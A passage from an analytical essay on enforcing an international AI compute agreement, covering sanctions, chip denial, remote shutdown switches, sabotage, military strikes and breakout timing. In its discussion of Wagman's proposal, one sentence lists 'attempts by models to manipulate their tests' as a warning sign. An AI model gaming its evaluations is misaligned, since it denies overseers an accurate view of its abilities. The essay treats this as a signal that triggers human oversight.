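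Controlling the research would mean monitoring people. MIRI estimates that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical to progress. It proposes placing auditors in AI companies, much as the US government keeps two inspectors at each nuclear power plant. These auditors could keep track of a few hundred well-known researchers fairly easily. But MIRI has not yet defined which research to restrict, and monitoring people would no longer be enough if AI systems could do the research themselves.

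Inspectors would also not know what a hidden project could achieve, because nobody would be doing the forbidden research openly. An international body could run a closely supervised project with as many chips as it suspects a violator has. This would show how dangerous the remaining hidden chips were, but the body would have to develop the technology that the agreement was meant to stop. MIRI takes no firm position on the idea.

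## What other states can do about a violation

The American strategist Fred Iklé examined what should follow when one state catches another breaking an arms agreement, first in a 1960 study for RAND and then in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. In the RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. Other states therefore have to decide how they will respond to a violation, and a violator can plan how to avoid the penalty as carefully as it plans how to hide what it is doing.

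Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, sets out Iklé's own answer. Iklé expected little from world opinion because the public soon forgets. He thought economic sanctions would restrain cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured state might drop the sanctions to pursue another policy. He also distinguished restorative military measures, which bring about the situation that would have existed without the agreement, from punitive ones, which go further, for example through a lasting military build-up.

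Iklé doubted that restorative measures would deter much. He summed up the cheater's view of them as "heads you lose, tails we're even", since a state that escapes detection wins and one that is caught only returns to where it started. This is the case where L is zero in the earlier formula. But a government that preferred joint restraint to a race does lose something when the race resumes. Deterring a government that signed only to slow its rivals down takes a punitive response, because it has no such loss to fear.

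### The available responses

Without a world government, the parties have to respond to a violation themselves. Their options differ in speed, cost and how much they would trouble a major power.

| Response | Who can act | Speed | Cost to those who respond | Effect on the United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming their own training | States with many chips and researchers | Weeks or months | The race starts again | Strong, because it threatens the violator's lead |
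| Sanctions | Any state, but mainly large trading partners | Days to adopt, often years to work | Lost trade and retaliation | Limited, since both can retaliate |
| Denying chips and equipment | Mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Days to adopt, months or years to work | Lost sales and more smuggling | Considerable for China, slight for the United States |
| Sabotage | A few states with strong intelligence services | Months to prepare, then hours | Retaliation, and exposure of secret methods | Possible, but uncertain and temporary |
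| Force | States with long-range weapons | Days, once they know the target | Possibly war | Possible only at the risk of nuclear war |

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can respond to a material breach by suspending or ending the treaty. A material breach is a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the other party can act alone, but if it has more, the others must all agree. One party can still suspend its own obligations without that agreement if the breach radically changes every party's position, and lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example. No court has to approve these steps in advance. The convention's default procedure allows three months for objections except in cases of special urgency, but the parties can write a shorter period into their treaty.

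A state that has prepared can quickly resume a banned activity after leaving a treaty. The United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty in February 2019 because of the disputed Russian missile, and left the treaty on 2 August. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have prohibited.

Resuming the banned activity is a useless response, however, if a state does not want what it gave up. Roberts notes that the United States was not going to answer Russian violations of the Biological Weapons Convention by rebuilding its own biological arsenal. A government that believed superintelligence would kill everyone would likewise not want to answer a violation by building it.

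Governments can adopt sanctions quickly. In 1990 the United Nations Security Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq four days after it invaded Kuwait. But according to Roberts, by 2001 other states had brought few violators back into compliance without a change of regime. States also tend to leave enforcement to those that feel threatened. Middle Eastern governments did little about North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments did little about Iraq's.

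Supporters of an AI limit expect more unity because they think superintelligence would endanger every country. On the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* argues that an alliance of powers that understood the danger would surround a reckless state. That is plausible if the state is close to superintelligence. But a small breach would produce only a weak model, and many governments would see no reason to give up trade over it.

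The violator may also be a company. Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) notes that a multilateral compute cap would have to regulate companies and individual researchers. It suggests looking beyond weapons inspectorates for models of enforcement, possibly to the International Criminal Court. Scher and colleagues raise the idea of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. But the court has no police, and neither the United States nor China is a member. Prosecution could deter researchers who defy their own government, but a government running a secret laboratory would protect its staff.

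### The Security Council veto

The Security Council can order every state to apply sanctions, and it can authorise force. Such a decision needs nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it by voting against it. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so the Council could open a session on Iran with eleven votes in favour, although Russia and China voted against (Yeni Şafak, *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*). Either country could have vetoed new sanctions at the same meeting.

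North Korea has no veto, and the Security Council imposed sanctions on it five days after its first nuclear test in 2006, but the sanctions did not make it disarm. As relations between the major powers worsened, North Korea also gained protection within the Council. China and Russia vetoed further sanctions in 2022, and in 2024 a Russian veto ended the work of the experts who monitored the existing ones.

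The United States or China could veto any UN Security Council resolution against itself. Other states could still impose their own sanctions. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but Russia continued the war. China has a much larger economy than Russia and can retaliate more forcefully. In 2025 it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare-earth metals and magnets, which manufacturers around the world need, and the two governments eventually agreed to a truce.

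In 2001 Roberts thought joint action against violators was feasible, partly because the worst violators were isolated states rather than rivals of equal strength. But the most important members of a compute agreement are rivals of equal strength.

Negotiators have found one way around the veto. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Council lifted its sanctions, but any major participant could declare that Iran was seriously failing to comply. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China called the step invalid and refused to recognise it. A compute agreement could likewise make a penalty take effect unless the accuser agreed to stop it, but no procedure can make a major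 power enforce a penalty against itself.

### Chips as a reward and a penalty

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency that would set safety rules and check whether states followed them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that came back into compliance could buy them again.

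The plan would begin with a registry that gives each chip a unique number, and Belfield thinks reports from six American and Taiwanese companies would be enough to start one. Random audits would follow, and later the chips themselves would have security features. Only a few countries have to take part because the supply chain is concentrated. The threat to withhold chips is credible, since the United States already restricts chip exports, and it carries little danger of war. An exporter that punishes the wrong state can apologise and resume deliveries.

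Withholding new chips works slowly, because a state that has already hidden 100,000 chips does not need another delivery to finish its training run. Belfield argues that stockpiling is difficult because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. That is true in an open race, but the MIRI draft would ban research into better AI chips, so old chips would stay useful for longer and the threat to withhold new ones would weaken. Belfield also wrote in 2024 that most assessments found smuggling to be fairly small, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's later estimate for China.

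The penalty would still be serious for China, which imports most of its new computing power. But Belfield thinks China would more likely be outside the agency than in it, and he expects Beijing to see the scheme as hostile. The penalty would have almost no effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and whose allies make them.

Chip features could make denial much faster. Belfield describes one version in which a chip needs a regularly renewed electronic permit and slows down or stops without it. Scher and colleagues mention a two-sided version but leave it out of their draft. In it, American and Chinese officials would install switches that let each country permanently shut off the other's declared clusters. Such a switch would take effect at once and kill nobody, but it would also give a rival power over hospitals, banks and armed forces that had come to depend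 on those chips. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any. Switches also wouldn't stop a secret laboratory, because a violator would equip it with chips that had none.

### Trade pressure and agreed warning signs

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, propose using pressure earlier, to obtain an agreement. They argue that China will reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. The same pressure could help enforce an agreement if Washington kept the ability to reapply it.

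Keeping that ability is difficult if relief from chip controls is what China receives for signing. Washington can stop future sales but cannot take back what it has already delivered, so it would have to release chips in stages, with each delivery depending on the latest inspections. China would want similar security against an American violation. It has no chip exports to withhold, and its nearest equivalent is restricting rare earths. The threat to restrict trade is believable because both governments have done so recently and a mistaken accusation would cost money rather than lives. But a purely economic penalty may not deter a government that expects a secret project to bring permanent supremacy.

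Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments agree on when to slow AI development instead of setting a general speed limit. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. When the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both would slow or pause specified kinds of development. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that each side is better off complying even without trusting the other.

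Agreeing on the warning signs in advance would prevent some arguments about what counts as danger. It would also make accidental war less likely, because a false alarm would lead to an unnecessary pause instead of an attack. However, several of the signs appear first inside a laboratory, where the developer can hide them or stop measuring them. A surge in chip use is easier for outsiders to notice. The pact still needs a penalty for a government that sees the signs and does not pause.

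Other states could publish a list of countries that violate the agreement. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body where Wagman chaired a risk group, does this for its standards against money laundering. It has no police, but when it lists countries with poor controls, banks become wary of doing business with them. Cloud companies and chip makers could become similarly wary of countries listed for violating the compute agreement. This would put pressure on a small state that wanted to host forbidden training, but few companies could afford to stop doing business with the United States or China.

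### MIRI's escalating measures

Under the MIRI draft, responses to a violation range from a request for information to the destruction of data centres. A state that suspects another of a violation notifies it. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Executive Council can then call for an inspection. If it finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, demand that the violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

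It can also recommend what the draft calls protective actions, which include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres. Scher and colleagues describe these as a last resort. Except in an emergency, states would first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A state that attacked would have to publish its reasons, name the targets and say what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate.

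The United States and China could each veto a finding of a violation. But the draft also lets a single state take protective action on "credible evidence", with the Council reviewing the decision afterwards. If the United States or China attacked on this basis, it could veto an unfavourable review of its own conduct. It would also be relying on the government it had just accused of breaking the agreement to keep a promise not to retaliate.

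The draft's definitions add to the danger because they count any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A company with 10,000 chips could exceed those limits in days, perhaps without its government's knowledge. The draft requires protective actions to be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out bombing in such a case, but a frightened or hostile government could cite the definition to justify it.

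Scher and colleagues reply that the threat has to be explicit to deter, especially when a government wrongly believes that superintelligence would benefit it. Spelling out the measures also lets the treaty restrict them. This is a reasonable argument for stating the rules before a crisis, but it holds only if the parties believe that someone would enforce them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, states would sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. They could begin with spying and covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally use missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think major powers are already in roughly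 this position. To make it more stable, they want governments to explain the steps of escalation to each other and to build data centres far from cities.

Critics, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack, but a state trying to stop a rival's AI project would have to attack first, based on intelligence about the rival's progress. Nobody has defined how much progress would justify an attack. The state might act too late, or against a project that posed no threat. The target could also spread its work over more sites or move it underground.

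Sabotage has a mixed record. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and went on to enrich more uranium than before. A similar attack on an AI project might corrupt a training run and delay the violator by weeks, which would sometimes be long enough for other measures to work. But the attacker would need access to computers that the violator had probably isolated from the outside world.

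A compute agreement would answer part of the critics' objection by drawing a clear line, since 10,000 undeclared chips are a violation whatever their owner intends. But sabotage could harm the agreement. Each state would have to tell its rivals where its chips were, and they could use the register of data centres to choose targets. A government that expected this would have a new reason to keep inspectors out.

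### What bombing achieved in Syria and Iran

In March 2007, Israeli intelligence obtained photographs of a nuclear reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert with North Korean help. Israel asked the United States to bomb it. President George W. Bush declined, because American intelligence agencies had found no plant for extracting plutonium and had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel destroyed the reactor on its own on 6 September. It said nothing in public until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to deny that there had been a reactor and to avoid retaliating. The public explanation in the MIRI draft would have removed the option of denial.

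The strike ended the project, and as far as anyone knows, Syria did not try again. But the strike also destroyed much of the evidence, and Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building. It let IAEA inspectors visit once, in 2008, then refused to let them return. The agency did not conclude until 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor, and nobody established what had become of the fuel.

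Iran had a far larger programme, and foreign governments knew far more about it. Israel began attacking its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. Both Iran and the IAEA confirm that uranium enrichment stopped, according to The Free Press Journal's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*. But inspectors lost track of the uranium Iran had already enriched. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium at 60 percent purity when the attacks began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

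Iran had been restricting inspections since 2021, and it suspended cooperation after the American strikes. Israel National News' *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff nearing breaking point* reports that by January 2026 inspectors had returned to all thirteen declared sites that the attacks had spared, but not to the three main sites that were bombed. Inspectors are supposed to check the uranium held there every month, but they had not done so for at least seven months. Iran had agreed to resume full inspections, then declared the deal void when the snapback restored UN sanctions. This automatic penalty worked as its designers intended, but it also ended the inspectors' best chance of access.

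Later in 2026, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that, according to IAEA head Rafael Grossi, provides for the agency to supervise Iran's nuclear material. The two governments then contradicted each other about whether inspectors would visit the bombed sites. Yeni Şafak reports that Grossi has since told the Security Council that inspectors can work only at the Bushehr power station. A confidential IAEA report in November 2026 proposed that inspectors return gradually, but the passages that Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) describes contain no timetable that Iran has accepted.

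A new enrichment facility at Isfahan is an especially clear example of this harm. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the attacks began that morning. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any uranium. Nobody outside the country can tell whether Iran has diverted anything, though, as Libnanews notes, this does not prove that it has.

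A strike on a secret AI laboratory would probably also delay the programme while leaving other states knowing less about it, and the trade would be worse than in Iran's case. Iran's uranium weighs hundreds of kilograms and needs further enrichment before it can go into a bomb, whereas the parameters of DeepSeek-V3 take up less than a terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Bombs could destroy the chips needed to train a larger model, but the attackers could not be sure they had destroyed every copy of the existing one. Inspectors would probably also lose access to the declared data centres.

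Force can also change what the target wants. Iraq began its large secret enrichment programme after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. Syria did nothing comparable after Israel bombed its reactor in 2007, and it is too early to say what Iran will do.

### Whether a response comes in time

Breakout time is the time from the start of a violation until the violator has the advantage it seeks. Detection and response together have to take less time than that. With 100,000 hidden chips, a training run the size of Grok-3's needs 133 days. Suppose other states discover it on day 60. If they spend 90 days on diplomacy before acting, they act on day 150, 17 days after the run has ended. If they have agreed beforehand on a response that takes effect within 30 days, it takes effect by day 90, at least 43 days before the run would end.

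The next table assumes that discovery always comes at the same point, 45 percent of the way through the run.

| Hidden run | Length | Day of discovery | Time left | Response in 30 days | Response in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 on 500,000 chips | 27 days | 12 | 15 days | Too late | Too late |
| Grok-3 on 100,000 chips | 133 days | 60 | 73 days | In time | Too late |
| Ten times Grok-3 on 500,000 chips | 266 days | 120 | 146 days | In time | In time |
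| Grok-3 on 10,000 chips | 3.6 years | 600 | 2 years | In time | In time |

MIRI's deadlines of five days for an explanation and 24 hours for access would fit within any of these periods if the accused state did not block the inspection. The Vienna Convention's three months would be too long for the first two runs, so a compute agreement would need its own deadline. Israel, which did not have to persuade a coalition, took about six months from seeing the photographs to bombing the Syrian reactor.

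A response can also be only partly in time. By day 90, the run on 100,000 chips is 68 percent complete, and the developers will have saved copies of the partly trained model along the way. If the response only interrupts the run, they can continue it elsewhere. The response has to deprive them of the chips or make the finished model worth less to them.

The parties can also lengthen the breakout time. If the agreement also forbids collecting the chips and building the site, which takes months, other states can respond before training starts. Scher and colleagues considered the more drastic step of dismantling AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this because it would also end the ordinary use of AI, and because they think monitoring can work without it.

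A faster response leaves less time to check the evidence. The United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998 and, according to Roberts, never persuaded critics that the factory had been involved in weapons work. If the evidence behind each accusation were 80 percent reliable and states acted on five of them, there would be a 67 percent chance that at least one target was innocent. That risk might be tolerable for a suspension of chip deliveries, which the exporters can reverse, but not for missile strikes on a nuclear power. A 30-day deadline therefore suits measures that states can undo best, such as stopping chip sales, switching off some declared clusters, or releasing the other parties from the limit.

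### Threats that nobody would carry out

An obvious objection is that a threat deters nobody if nobody would carry it out, and it is hard to imagine an American president bombing a data centre near Beijing over a training run. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their reactors and enrichment plants came under attack. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials hinted at doing so in 1969, but neither country attacked.

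Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack. In May 2025 India and Pakistan struck each other's air bases, and a month later Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers far from the front. A threat can also deter a violator even if it is unlikely to be carried out, as long as the possible loss is large enough. By the earlier formula, a violator that would gain 10 from success and lose 1,000 in a war is deterred if the chance of that loss is above 1 percent. If other states had an even chance of detecting the violation in time, the violator would be deterred if it saw a more than 2 percent chance that they would attack after detecting it.

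However, this is a poor foundation for a treaty. The state making the threat would suffer too, so its rival might put the chance of it following through below 2 percent, and one misjudgement could start the war. Leaders who thought superintelligence would kill everyone might accept that risk, as MIRI expects them to, but those who were less afraid would probably look for a reason to wait.

Resuming training is a more believable threat, because a state can carry it out on its own territory without attacking anyone. It may also remove the gain that tempted the violator. Suppose China is running the 133-day project and the United States, which has about 16 million H100-equivalents, discovers it on day 60. Even if the United States took 30 days to reassemble its researchers and then used only a tenth of its chips, it could complete a run of the same size in about eight days. It would finish around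 day 98, five weeks before China.

China would find it harder to answer an American violation. With a tenth of its roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, it would need 67 days and finish on day 157, more than three weeks late. With half of them, it would need 13 days and finish on day 103. A freeze that kept enough chips working on both sides would therefore strengthen this threat. Dismantling the chips would lengthen the breakout time but leave the other parties less able to catch up.

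These figures assume that the violator has no better algorithms than its rivals. If its secret research had made training nine times as efficient, the equivalent of efficiency tripling each year for two years, the Americans would need 75 days with a tenth of their chips and would finish a month too late. They could still win by using half of their chips. The figures also assume that both states want the same model, but a violator might need only a small lead in one military use.

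The parties could limit the danger of a renewed race by allowing each other to match a violation but not exceed it. If one party secretly trained a model on the scale of Grok-3, the others could train models up to that scale. Since stronger models than Grok-3 already exist, matching such a violation would add little risk, and a violator should expect its rivals to do it. The threat to match becomes less credible as the hidden project approaches superintelligence, because a government that feared the technology would not want to build it too. That government would then have to rely on shutting down the violator's chips or on force.
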